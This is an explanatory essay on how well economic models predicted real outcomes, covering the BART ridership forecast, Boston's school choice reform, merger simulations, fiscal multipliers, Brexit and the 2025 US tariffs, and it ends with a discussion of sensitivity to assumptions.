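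McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened and fitted a multinomial logit. In this formula, each way of getting to work has a score V, which depends on its cost, its travel time and the traveler's circumstances. The probability that a traveler picks option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … ].

To forecast BART's share, the team added BART to each commuter's options and calculated its scores from fares and travel times. They assumed BART was like the bus in features nobody had measured, such as comfort.

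McFadden reports that the team forecast BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, and that it carried 6.2 percent in 1975. The official forecast was about 15 percent. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), the official forecast of total ridership in 1975 was also far too high, at 258,500 riders against an actual 131,400.

The 6.3 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. Kenneth Train, a member of the Berkeley project, published more detailed results in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel* (1977), which first gives the forecast with every option included, and then a version that leaves out walking to a BART station. The table shows the percentage of commuters using each kind of transport.

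| | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast, without walking to BART | Actual, without those who walked to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The last two columns match McFadden's published figures in every row, so the famous forecast is almost certainly the second one. With all options included, the model overestimated BART's share by about 80 percent. It predicted that 7.5 percent of commuters would walk to a station, but only 0.6 percent (four people in the sample) did. Train removed that option after seeing the model fail on it.

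Even the second forecast was partly lucky. The shares imply that only about 39 of the 631 remaining commuters used BART, so the actual figure of 6.2 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point. McFadden wrote in 2001 that "we were lucky to be so accurate" (quoted in Pathak and Shi 2017, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*), but still thought the study was strong evidence that models of individual choice could outperform the older methods. With all options included, the model's forecast of 12.3 percent was only slightly closer to the actual share than the official forecast of 15 percent.

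### Three suspects

Train considered three explanations for the errors.

The logit formula was the most obvious possible cause of the error. It assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of any two options stays the same whatever other options exist. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the town adds an identical blue bus. The formula then predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, although drivers have no reason to switch. A logit can therefore overpredict the use of public transport when a new kind arrives. Train's model predicted a share of 25.9 percent for all public transport, 37 percent above the actual 18.9 percent. Two models without this assumption still overpredicted the share by 35 and 22 percent, so the formula was at most part of the problem.

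Another possibility was that walking to BART had some drawback that walking to a bus did not. Train refitted the model to data collected after BART opened and found that commuters avoided walking to BART significantly more than its measured cost and travel time could explain. Train wondered whether people disliked walking through the parking lots around the stations, but found no significant sign that they minded a minute's walk to BART more than a minute's walk to a bus. Whatever the drawback was, the team could not have estimated it from data collected before BART opened.

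The data on walking times were also wrong. The project described the 1975 bus network by taking a computer model of the network planned for 1980 and removing the routes that didn't exist yet. But nobody increased the walking times to match, so the data understated how long commuters had to walk to a bus stop. This would explain why the forecasting model still overpredicted bus use after Train removed the option of walking to BART. Train called these conclusions tentative because the team was still calculating the correct walking times by hand.

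McFadden concluded that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. Errors like these offset each other in the total, but only slightly in Train's full forecast. The model overpredicted the share of people walking to BART by 6.9 percentage points and underpredicted the share reaching it in other ways by 1.4 points.

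Removing an option was a reasonable way to find the fault, because a logit can predict how people will divide among the remaining options. But the corrected forecast doesn't count as a successful prediction, because planners in 1973 could only have guessed that they should leave out people who would walk to the station.

### Boston's schools

Forty years later, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi published forecasts of the effects of a school choice reform in Boston before anyone could know the outcome. Boston families rank public schools for a child starting kindergarten, and a computer assigns places using the rankings, priorities for groups such as younger siblings, and a lottery. Families gain nothing by misstating their preferences under this procedure, so the rankings are good evidence of what they want.

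Until 2013 the city had three zones, and families could choose schools in their own zone, within a mile of home, or from a short citywide list. In 2014 the city replaced the zones with a list for each home address, mainly the schools within a mile and the nearest schools in the better performance tiers. For the average applicant to K1, an optional year before compulsory schooling, the reform removed 16 schools from the available choices, added about 3 and kept 9. The mayor had asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several possible plans, and the city used their report to choose this one.

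Pathak and Shi published their methods and forecasts for the new plan in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before families submitted their rankings. Publishing both in advance is the most demanding of the four grades of test described earlier. One of the models took too long to estimate, so they published only its specification in advance and added its forecasts a year later.

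A study of school choice in Boston compared a logit with a simple rule that requires no estimation. In the logit, a school's appeal depends on factors such as walking distance, whether a sibling goes there and test scores. Under the simple rule, families put the child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then any suitable program for children learning English. After that they prefer schools in a better tier, and the closest school within a tier. Boston's school officials had used similar ideas in their own analysis. The study also used a mixed logit, which took longer to run and lets tastes differ between families who look alike in the data. Its results were nearly identical to the ordinary logit's.

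Pathak and Shi (2018), in a later version of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, compare the forecasts with the results in 14 neighborhoods. They measured three outcomes that had been central to the city's debate:

- the chance that a child gets into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranks all such schools first
- the average walking distance to the assigned school
- the number of children left without a place after the first round

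The table gives the overall error across neighborhoods (the root mean squared error), where smaller is better. K2 is the first compulsory year.

| | Simple rule, forecast applicants | Logit, forecast applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants | Logit, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: chance of a good school (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| K1: distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
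| K1: children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2: chance of a good school (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| K2: distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2: children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

The first two columns show Pathak and Shi's original forecasts. The logit was clearly better for K1, but for K2 the simple rule was slightly better on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi had expected the logit to win in both grades, because it had generally done so when they predicted 2013 from 2012 data.

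They then found the cause by replacing their forecast of who would apply, which they had based on the previous four years' records, with data on the children who actually applied. When they ran the same models on these data (the last two columns of the table), the logit beat the simple rule in every row, though only narrowly for the number of children without a place.

Giving the simple rule the right applicants raised its error for a good K2 school from 13 to 22 points. A sound model should not get worse when its inputs improve, so the rule's original success came from errors that cancelled each other out. The rule greatly overstated how much families care about the tiers. It predicted that more than half of applicants would rank a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 percent did.

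Pathak and Shi also ran the opposite check, combining the forecast numbers of applicants with the choices that families actually made. The error for K1 children without a place was 22, the same as in the original logit forecast, so even perfect knowledge of families' preferences would not have reduced it.

Pathak and Shi then re-estimated the logit with rankings from after the reform, in case the new plan had changed what families wanted. The city's new website showed each school's tier, which could have made families care more about tiers. But the new estimates gave about the same errors as the old ones, so the preferences estimated under the old zones were still a good guide under the new plan. Some of the error did come from assuming that every family ranks up to ten options. When Pathak and Shi used the number each family actually ranked, the re-estimated logit's error for a good K2 school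 fell from 13 to 7 points.

### Why were the applicants wrong?

The forecast of K2 applicants contained three large errors. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue from K1, but 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new applicants, but there were 1,875. They also expected 31 percent of applicants to qualify for programs for children learning English, but only 15 percent did.

The researchers thought they might have avoided the first error, which came from misunderstanding how the city records continuing pupils. They could hardly have foreseen the error about English learners, because a different office had changed the qualifying test and even the enrollment staff they worked with hadn't anticipated the effect.

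The shortage of new applicants is harder to classify. If Boston had fewer kindergarten-aged children, the logit was sound and an input was wrong. If families chose charter schools, private schools or nearby towns instead, the model was incomplete because it covers only the choice among Boston's public schools. If the new plan led them to choose these alternatives, the shortage was also part of the policy's effect. Pathak and Shi could not tell these explanations apart without reliable counts of kindergarten-aged children in 2013 and 2014.

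A researcher who can replace inputs after a model fails can keep trying until one seems to explain the failure. Pathak and Shi's correction is more convincing than Train's because they replaced the forecast of applicants with the city's actual list, which left them no choices to make, and did so for every model. Train dropped the one option on which the model had done worst.

In the 2017 draft of their study, they concluded that such models can predict effectively as long as the forecasts of auxiliary inputs are accurate. But in the 2018 version, they wrote that accurately predicting the outcome of a reform with a structural model "remains an elusive goal". The conclusions differ because the first is about the model of families' choices, which passed its test, and the second is about the forecast the city received, which included the wrong applicants.

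### How economists simulate a merger

When two competing companies want to merge, competition authorities need to know whether prices will rise. Economists often answer with a merger simulation. Suppose two companies each sell 60 tubs of yogurt a day at $4 a tub. The simulation has five steps.

1. Estimate demand. Past sales show that a company that raises its price by $1 loses 30 tubs a day, and that 10 of those sales go to the other company.
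2. Assume how companies set prices. Usually the economist assumes that each company chooses its most profitable price, taking the other's price as given.
3. Work out the costs. If a company raises its price by one cent, it gains 60 cents on its 60 tubs and loses 0.3 tubs. At the most profitable price these balance, so it must earn $2 on each tub, and a tub costs $2 to make.
4. Change the owner. If one company owns both brands, a third of the lost customers switch to its other brand, so a price rise that did not pay before now does.
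5. Solve for the new prices. Both rise to $4.50, or by 12.5 percent.

Only the demand estimates come directly from data. The economist never observes the $2 cost, but infers it from the assumption about pricing. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve, as the section on sensitivity explains. The next table shows what would happen if the demand estimates and the price before the merger were right but some of the other assumptions were wrong.

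| What is true | Price after the merger | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the simulation assumes | $4.50 | +12.5% |
| The merger also cuts the cost of a tub to $1.50 | $4.25 | +6.25% |
| The companies were already setting prices together, and a tub costs $1 | $4.00 | 0% |

If the price rises by less than forecast, the economist can't tell from the price alone whether the merger cut costs or the companies weren't competing before it. The companies' accounts would help, because a production cost of $1 a tub would contradict the pricing assumption even before the merger.

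### How accurate are merger simulations?

In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke complained that economists who simulate outcomes like these had not shown that their predictions were reasonably accurate, and seemed to favor the approach "as a matter of principle". The evidence at the time was thin and mostly discouraging. Pathak and Shi cite Craig Peters, who found in 2006 that simulations of five American airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices afterward. Peters traced much of the error to the supply side, meaning that the airlines' costs changed or that they did not set prices as the simulations assumed. The yogurt table left the same two possibilities, and the airline fares could not fully separate them either. In 2008 Orley Ashenfelter and Daniel Hosken argued that direct estimates of mergers' price effects differed markedly from simulated ones.

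Simulation did better on a merger of two painkiller sellers in Sweden. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven compared a simulation from the official investigation with prices over the two years after the merger. The simulation had predicted that the merging companies would raise their prices by 34 percent, and they raised them by 42 percent, or 35 percent relative to a comparison group.

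This is impressive, but it was a relatively easy case. The simulation predicted a large rise because customers rarely switched between types of painkiller, and the two companies were the only competitors in the largest segment. Many models using those facts would have predicted a large rise, though not necessarily one of 34 percent. A single merger can't show how often simulations succeed.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, examined 101 mergers between makers of consumer packaged goods, the kind supermarkets sell. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than the mergers produced, but they identified the mergers that led to large price changes better than two simpler methods that authorities use. The first, a structural presumption, treats a merger as harmful if it leaves too few competitors or gives the merged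 company too large a market share. The second is an approximation that uses a formula to estimate the pressure on prices without solving for the new prices.

An earlier study of such mergers suggests one reason why the simulations overpredicted. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) found that the average effect on prices was between −0.6 and 1.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points, so many mergers must have been followed by lower prices. A simulation like the yogurt example can never predict a fall, because owning a competing product only gives a company a reason to raise prices. Unless the economist adds cost savings or some other change, the forecasts will be too high on average.

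### Mergers that never happened

Both studies could measure price changes only for completed mergers. Authorities try to stop the most harmful mergers, and Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated in 2023 that American agencies act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6 percent. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how well simulations would have predicted price changes for the mergers that the agencies stopped.

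This selection can also make a good simulation look biased. Suppose companies propose ten mergers, and a simulation predicts that each will raise prices by 8 percent. Five would raise prices by 4 percent and five by 12 percent, so the simulation is right on average. The authority learns from company documents which five are worse and blocks them. The other five go ahead and raise prices by 4 percent, half of what the simulation predicted.

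Nobody knows how much of the overprediction in the 101 mergers comes from selection. If much of it does, an authority that scaled down every simulated price rise by the same proportion would underestimate the harm from some of the mergers it now blocks.

### Adequacy for purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who has written about climate models, argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on how closely the model resembles its target, but also on who uses it, how they use it and in what circumstances. On this view, a biased model can be the best guide to a decision.

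For example, suppose an authority has enough staff to challenge two of the five mergers in the next table.

| Merger | Simulated price rise | Combined market share | Actual price rise if completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 45% | −1% |
| B | 6% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 8% | 50% | 1% |
| D | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| E | 20% | 40% | 10% |

The simulation overstates every price rise, and its average forecast is three times the actual average. But an authority that challenges the two mergers with the highest simulated price rises will stop D and E, the two that would hurt customers. If it chooses by market share instead, it will stop A and C, which are harmless.

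The same simulation is inadequate for other purposes. A court that used it to set compensation for customers would award far too much. An authority that challenged every merger with a simulated rise above 5 percent would stop B and C needlessly. If the authority knew from past mergers that the forecasts tend to be too high, it could keep the same model, raise the threshold to 10 percent and make the right decision in all five cases.

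The 2026 result fits this pattern, but it shows only that simulation beat the two simpler methods. Simulation could still make too many mistakes to justify blocking a merger without other evidence.

Parker's view also helps in judging the Boston forecasts, because the city needed to know which of eight plans was best. Pathak and Shi checked how forecast errors affected that comparison. As a reference, they used a logit model estimated from families' choices after the reform and applied to the actual applicants. They then counted, across all outcomes and neighborhoods, how often another forecast ranked a pair of plans in the opposite order from the reference.

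With the correct applicants, the original logit reversed 5 percent of the comparisons. With the previous year's applicants, much as in the report the city had used, it reversed 16 percent, and the simple rule reversed 32 percent. Guessing would reverse about half. These figures somewhat overstate the logit's accuracy, because the reference is also a logit and nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have worked.

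The errors were large in some neighborhoods. With the previous year's applicants, the logit predicted that a K1 child in Allston-Brighton would have a 96 percent chance of a good school under the plan Boston adopted, one of the best results among the eight plans. The reference forecast put the chance at 78 percent, and only the old three-zone system did worse. Pathak and Shi concluded that Boston might have chosen a different plan if it had known who would apply.

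## Whole-economy forecasts: austerity, Brexit and tariffs

Economists have checked merger simulations against a hundred mergers, but they have only one case of the United Kingdom leaving the European Union. To estimate what would have happened without a policy that covers a whole country, they have to use other countries, firms that the policy affected less than others, or, for budget cuts, the forecasts themselves.

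### Budget cuts and forecast errors

In 2010 many European governments were planning several years of spending cuts and tax rises. How much these would hurt growth depended on the fiscal multiplier, the change in output per unit of budget change. With a multiplier of 0.5, cuts worth 1 percent of GDP lower GDP by 0.5 percent. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said it was an error to think that austerity threatened growth, while others expected unusually large multipliers.

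Suppose a forecaster expects two countries to grow by 3 percent without cuts, and assumes a multiplier of 0.5.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts (percent of GDP) | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast growth | 2.5 | 1 |
| Actual growth if the multiplier is 0.5, but a slump abroad costs both countries 1 point | 1.5 | 0 |
| Forecast error | −1 | −1 |
| Actual growth if there is no slump, but the multiplier is 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
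| Forecast error | −1 | −4 |

Country A's error is the same in both cases, so country A alone can't show what went wrong. The comparison with B can. The forecaster knew both governments' plans and had already subtracted their effect. If the multiplier is right, only surprises are left, and surprises have no reason to be worse where the planned cuts are larger. In general,

forecast error = (assumed multiplier − actual multiplier) × planned cuts + other shocks.

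The slope of the forecast errors against the planned cuts therefore estimates the error in the assumed multiplier, as long as the other shocks are unrelated to the plans.

In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, Blanchard and Leigh (2013) tested forecasts made by their own institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in April 2010 for growth in 26 European economies in 2010 and 2011. They regressed the forecast errors on planned deficit cuts and found a slope of −1.095, with a standard error of about 0.26. Output was therefore about 1 percent lower than forecast for each extra 1 percent of GDP in planned cuts. The forecasters had not recorded a single multiplier, but Blanchard and Leigh infer from earlier studies and IMF documents that they had assumed about 0.5 on average, which would put the actual multiplier at about 1.6.

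This was not visible in the average forecast error. Across the 26 economies, growth over the two years was on average 0.2 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast.

Blanchard and Leigh suggest why the multiplier had grown. Central banks normally soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already near zero. Households and firms that couldn't borrow also had to cut their spending as soon as their incomes fell. These conditions mattered less from 1997 to 2008 and in 14 emerging economies in 2010, and the slope was close to zero in both cases, which fits this explanation. It seems that a multiplier of 0.5 was a good assumption in normal times and that forecasters kept using it in the crisis.

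### Was it really the multiplier?

The governments that planned the largest cuts were often those in the worst trouble. If forecasters underestimated that trouble, their errors would be correlated with the planned cuts even if they had the right multiplier. Blanchard and Leigh therefore controlled for government debt, household debt, the state of the banks and the market's assessment of default risk, all measured when the IMF made its forecasts or earlier. The estimated relationship between planned cuts and forecast errors barely changed. Governments with ambitious plans also did not cut much further than they had announced, since each extra point of planned cuts came with 1.06 points of actual cuts.

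They did not accept controls for what happened later, such as a rise in a government's borrowing costs, because slow growth could have caused the rise. That is a good reason, but it leaves a gap. If the debt crisis hit hardest in the countries with the largest planned cuts, and would have done so without the cuts, some of the slope belongs to the crisis. (When they included the later change in default risk anyway, the slope was −0.84.)

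Other critics thought that a few countries drove the result. Without Germany and Greece, which had the two largest policy changes, the slope shrinks to −0.78 but is still statistically significant. OECD research reported by VoxEU, however, suggests that the finding depends on including Greece. Blanchard and Leigh found weaker slopes for later forecasts. The slope was −0.47 for forecasts made in 2011, which was not significant, and −0.36 for those made in 2012. They suggest that forecasters had begun to learn, or that multipliers had come down. The CPB, a Dutch economic research institute, repeated the exercise and found signs of high multipliers in 2009 but less convincing evidence for 2012 and 2013.

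So the case that forecasters underestimated the cost of cuts early in the crisis is fairly strong, but the size of their error is uncertain. Blanchard and Leigh cautioned that their finding doesn't mean governments should have avoided cuts, because the short-run cost is only one consideration.

### A Britain that voted to remain

Blanchard and Leigh could compare 26 countries, but only Britain voted for Brexit, so economists have to estimate how it would have performed if it had voted to remain in June 2016. They usually use a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that matches Britain's performance before the vote. The weights stay fixed after the vote, and the estimated effect is the gap between Britain's actual performance and that average.

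Here is a simplified version with invented figures for growth per person, in percent.

| | Decade before the vote | Decade after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The country that voted | 10 | 4 |
| Country A | 16 | 20 |
| Country B | 4 | 4 |
| Country C | 10 | 5 |

An equal mix of A and B grew by 10 percent before the vote, a perfect match, and by 12 percent after it. Compared with that mix, the vote reduced growth by 8 points. But C was also a perfect match, and compared with C, the vote reduced growth by 1 point. Real studies match dozens of quarterly figures rather than one figure for a decade, which rules out many mixtures. The Critic, a British magazine, objects that plenty of mixtures still fit the past closely and then diverge. The shoe model had the same problem, since two elasticities fitted the base year equally well.

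Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, compared Britain with five averages of 33 countries. Between the referendum and early 2025, British GDP per person grew by 4 percent, which was between 6 and 10 percent less than the averages. They took the mean, 8 percent, as their estimate of the loss. Their synthetic control, which gave one of the largest losses, put 61 percent of its weight on the United States, 11 percent on Estonia and 9.5 percent on Greece.

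Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, thinks this is a strange benchmark for how Britain would have done without Brexit. The British economy has grown by about 12 percent since 2016, and another 8 percent would have made it the fastest growing in the G7 apart from the United States. Jessop argues that America was the real outlier, with its cheap energy, large fiscal stimulus and AI boom, and that Britain did about as well per person as France and Germany.

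Part of this objection is inconsistent with Bloom and colleagues' own figures. Their unweighted average gives the United States one thirty-third of the weight and still produces one of the largest losses. However, that average relies on small, fast-growing economies that have little in common with Britain, which is Jessop's other complaint. Springford (2025) reports in *The Economic Impact of Brexit, Nine Years On* that a synthetic control without the United States gave about the same loss as one with it. But that comparison stops in mid-2022, so it doesn't show whether the later American boom inflates the estimates for 2025.

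France and Germany are also poor comparisons. Two countries are a small sample, and Britain had been growing faster than France before the referendum. If Brexit also hurt Britain's trading partners, comparing Britain with them understates the loss. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison.

| Britain compared with | Estimated loss of GDP | Date |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, or the G7 average | none | mid-2022 |
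| Springford's synthetic control | 5% (3% to 6.7% with other sets of countries) | mid-2022 |
| Five averages of 33 countries | 6% to 10% | early 2025 |

Deutsche Bank's own synthetic control gives a loss of about 4 percent, according to Euronews (2026). The estimate also depends on the rule for choosing weights. *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control* (2025) puts the loss since the start of 2020 at 5.2 percent of Britain's total output with the ordinary method, and between 3.4 and 4.1 percent with three alternative rules.

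### More and less exposed firms

Other countries differ from Britain in many ways besides Brexit, and the pandemic affected each differently. Bloom and colleagues therefore also compared British firms with one another. They surveyed thousands of firms and scored each from 0 to 1 on its ties to the EU before the referendum, averaging six measures such as the share of sales exported to the EU and the share of staff from there. Then they checked whether firms with closer ties fell behind the others after 2016, compared with the years before.

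The vote lowered investment growth by 1.7 percentage points a year for a firm with an average EU-ties score of about 0.1, relative to a firm with no ties. Over the seven years to 2023, that left investment about 12 percent lower. Employment growth and productivity growth were each about half a point a year lower. Together these effects imply that GDP was 6 percent lower. Controlling for how badly Covid hit each firm made little difference, because most of the firms it hit did not have close ties to the EU.

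This is better evidence that Brexit was the cause, but it has the missing intercept problem because the calculation assumes that Brexit had no effect on firms without EU ties. Those firms may have lost customers as the whole economy weakened, or gained from lower wages and interest rates. The country comparison includes these indirect effects, but also the effects of everything else that happened to Britain.

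The two methods now give closer estimates of the investment loss. Bloom and colleagues first put it at 12 to 18 percent, with the higher figure coming from the country comparison. With data to the end of 2025, the range is 12 to 13 percent. The estimated GDP loss is still 6 to 8 percent.

### The recession that did not come

Before the referendum, the British government published separate short-run and long-run forecasts. HM Treasury's *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (2016) covered the two years after a vote to leave, with a "shock" and a "severe shock" scenario.

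| | Shock | Severe shock | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with a vote to remain | −3.6% | −6.0% | −1.7% to −2.5% by 2018 (estimate) |
| Recession | four quarters of shrinking output | deeper | none |
| Value of sterling | −12% | −15% | fell about 15% |
| House prices compared with a vote to remain | −10% | −18% | rose about 7% |

The rows need different tests. The published accounts show no recession, so that prediction was wrong. The GDP figure is a policy effect, which has to be estimated. The estimate in the table, by Benjamin Born and others and cited by Bloom and colleagues, comes from a synthetic control. If that estimate is right, the Treasury correctly predicted the direction of the effect but overstated its size by about 45 to 110 percent.

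The house price forecast was also relative to a vote to remain, so a 7 percent rise doesn't refute it by itself. But the milder scenario was correct only if prices would have risen by 19 percent after a vote to remain.

Springford traces the miss to particular assumptions. The Treasury's scenarios assumed that Britain would leave quickly and face new trade barriers, but it kept its old trading terms until the end of 2020. They also assumed that borrowing costs would rise, but these fell, partly because the Bank of England eased its policy. The Treasury had stated that it was holding monetary policy fixed, so it was forecasting the effect of a vote to leave if the central bank did nothing. That is of limited use to a voter who expects the bank to act. These were wrong assumptions about policy, but the Treasury also overestimated how much uncertainty would reduce spending, which was a fault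 in the model.

### The long-run forecasts

Most long-run forecasts of Brexit compare a Britain inside the EU with one that has fully adjusted to being outside, perhaps after 10 or 15 years, without modelling the years in between. Most start from a gravity model of trade between countries, similar to the models transport planners use. EU members trade far more with each other than such a model predicts. Economists used this gap to estimate that replacing membership with a free trade agreement would cut British trade by about 15 percent or more, and then estimated how the lost trade would affect productivity.

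The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, arrived at a long-run loss of 4 percent by averaging 13 estimates that ranged from 1.8 to 10 percent. Springford's list shows that much of the spread comes from different assumptions about the link between trade and productivity.

| Assumption about productivity | Number of estimates | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are equally efficient at any size | 4 | 2.2% |
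| Larger plants are more efficient | 3 | 3.9% |
| Trade also affects innovation and learning | 6 | 5.4% |

The outcome can't yet show which assumption is best, because estimates of the actual loss vary about as much as the forecasts did. In Springford (2023), *Are the costs of Brexit big or small?*, the economist Graham Gudgin calls the loss negligible, Jessop puts it at about 1 percent, and Bloom and colleagues' largest estimate is 10 percent.

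Forecasts made around the time of the Brexit referendum averaged a loss of about 4 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was 4 to 6 percent by 2021 and 6 to 8 percent by 2025, so they judge the forecasts accurate over five years and too low over ten.

The five-year match is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it seems. The forecasts were mainly about trade barriers, which began in January 2021, and trade with the EU did not fall significantly before then. The largest productivity losses in the firm data came between 2018 and 2020, when firms were putting off investment and managers were busy preparing for Brexit. Much of the loss by 2021 therefore came from causes that the forecasts had mostly left out. The forecasts seem to have been right for partly wrong reasons, as McFadden's team was about BART.

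Trade data provide a more direct check, but the result also depends on the comparison. Economists at the London School of Economics compared firms' trade with the EU and their trade with the rest of the world, and estimated that Brexit had reduced total goods exports by only 6.4 percent and imports by 3.1 percent by the end of 2022. Springford compared Britain with other countries and estimated that goods exports were 15 percent lower and imports 13 percent lower, close to the forecast. British trade with the rest of the world had also been weak. If Brexit caused that weakness, for example by making Britain a worse place to build cars for any market, the comparison within firms understates its effect; otherwise, the comparison between countries overstates it.

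*How are our Brexit forecasting assumptions performing?* (2023), by the UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), found that migration had been higher than assumed and investment much weaker than the OBR had expected before the referendum, while trade was broadly in line with its assumptions. The OBR kept its assumption that Brexit would reduce long-run productivity by 4 percent.

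### The American tariffs of 2025

Frankel (2025) writes in *Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash the economy in 2025?* that when Donald Trump took office in January 2025, most economists worried that high tariffs would raise inflation and lower real incomes. The tariffs took effect, but the economy did not slump, and prices rose by less than many forecasters had predicted in April.

An invented example shows how to find out why a forecast like this missed. Suppose imports are a tenth of consumer spending. A forecaster expects tariffs to rise by 20 points and shops to pass on the whole cost, and therefore predicts that consumer prices will rise by an extra 2 percent. They rise by only an extra 0.5 percent, an error of 1.5 points. But tariffs actually rose by 10 points. With the correct tariff, the same model gives 1 percent, so the wrong policy assumption accounts for 1 point of the error.

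To explain the other half point, the forecaster can compare imported goods with domestic ones. If imported goods became 5 percent dearer relative to domestic goods, shops passed on only half of the tariff, and the model was wrong about how shops set prices. If they became 10 percent dearer, the model was right, and something unrelated, such as cheaper oil, held down all prices. (This works only if domestic producers didn't use the tariffs as an opportunity to raise their own prices.)

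For the real tariffs, there is good evidence that forecasters assumed the wrong policy. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman compared the announced rates with the rates importers actually paid, allowing for exemptions and delays. They concluded that a key reason for the small effect on prices was that the tariffs in force were much lower than those announced, according to Conversable Economist's *Tariffs and inflation* (2026). Rates and coverage also kept changing, which the Tax Foundation thinks probably discouraged investment and hiring.

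Importers also had time to prepare. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the drug company Eli Lilly shipped about $42 billion of ingredients for its weight-loss drugs from Ireland to the United States in the first four months of 2025. In Advisor Perspectives' *What We Got Wrong In 2025* (2025), a forecaster who had expected the tariffs to upend the economy lists such stockpiling as a reason for the mistake. A model that compares the economy before and after full adjustment does not predict such delays, so they count against a forecast for 2025 but not against a forecast of the eventual effect.

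The models did better at predicting who pays for tariffs. The Ripon Forum, a policy magazine, cites a study in which American businesses and consumers bore 96 percent of the cost and foreign exporters the rest, much as in 2018. But many American firms absorbed the cost themselves to keep their customers, so shoppers paid less than a model with full pass-through would predict. Frankel thinks importers held back from raising prices partly because they didn't know whether the tariffs would last, and he expected more of the effect to show up in 2026. If so, the forecasts have the same flaw Lucas found in forecasts of investment tax credits, which treated every credit as permanent.

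Frankel also suggests that the tariffs may have reduced incomes while the AI boom fully offset the loss. The boom would then be an unrelated shock, like the rise in incomes that hid half of the coffee tax's effect. This explanation is hard to test because no other economy is similar enough to the United States to show how it would have grown with the boom but without the tariffs.

Counterfactuals also matter for jobs and revenue. Manufacturing employment fell by 89,000 between April 2025 and February 2026, but the Tax Foundation notes that this broadly continued an existing trend, so the fall is little evidence that the tariffs destroyed factory jobs. There is also no sign of the revival that supporters of the tariffs wanted. The Ripon Forum puts the 2025 tax increase at about $200 billion. It estimates the annual cost at about $237 billion to $284 billion, depending on which tariffs and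 proposals it includes, so a revenue forecast is hard to judge without knowing which tariffs it assumed.

The modest price rises of 2025 are weak evidence of how much prices would rise if a government imposed the April 2025 tariff rates in full. Importers paid lower rates than these, sold goods they had stocked in advance, and had reason to hope the tariffs would soon end.

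## Sensitivity to assumptions and what it shows

The estimates behind the official forecast of Brexit's long-run cost covered a wide range, in large part because they assumed different links between trade and productivity. Faced with a range like this, many people reason as follows:

1. The prediction changes when an assumption changes.
2. Nobody knows whether the assumption is true.
3. So the model is worthless.

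The first two steps are often correct, but the third doesn't follow from them, because they leave out how far the prediction moves, whether anyone could learn more about the assumption, and what decision depends on the answer.

### Why a prediction should depend on its assumptions

In the coffee model, a tax of t dollars lowers sales by t × b × s / (b + s) cups, where b is the number of cups buyers give up for each extra dollar and s is the number sellers add. With b at 200, s at 300 and a 50-cent tax, sales fall by 60 cups. They would fall by 37.5 cups if b were 100, and by about 86 if b were 400.

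A model's prediction should depend on the assumption about how readily people switch from coffee to tea. The same tax would reduce sales by less in a town of devoted coffee drinkers than in a town where everyone is happy with tea. A model that predicted 60 cups for both towns would be wrong about at least one of them.

Sensitivity also shows what to measure. Suppose the analyst's best guesses are still 200 and 300, but either could be off by 50.

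| Uncertain number | Range | Fall in sales | Tax revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' response (b) | 150 to 250 | 50 to 68 cups | $275 to $266 |
| Sellers' response (s) | 250 to 350 | 56 to 64 cups | $272 to $268 |

A town with money for only one study would do better to study its buyers, because uncertainty about them changes the predicted fall in sales more than twice as much as the other source of uncertainty does. Neither study is needed to predict revenue, which stays within about $5 of $270 throughout.

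An assumption also has to change some prediction before it can be tested against an outcome. The value of b affects how far sales fall after the tax, so the fall will be evidence about b. In the test of the 2018 tariffs, by contrast, the test could not reject any alternative value of the elasticity that hardly affected predicted welfare. Someone must also be able to check the changed prediction in time. The two versions of the shoe model gave different forecasts, but only for a year after the tariff had ended.

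### When sensitivity does defeat a conclusion

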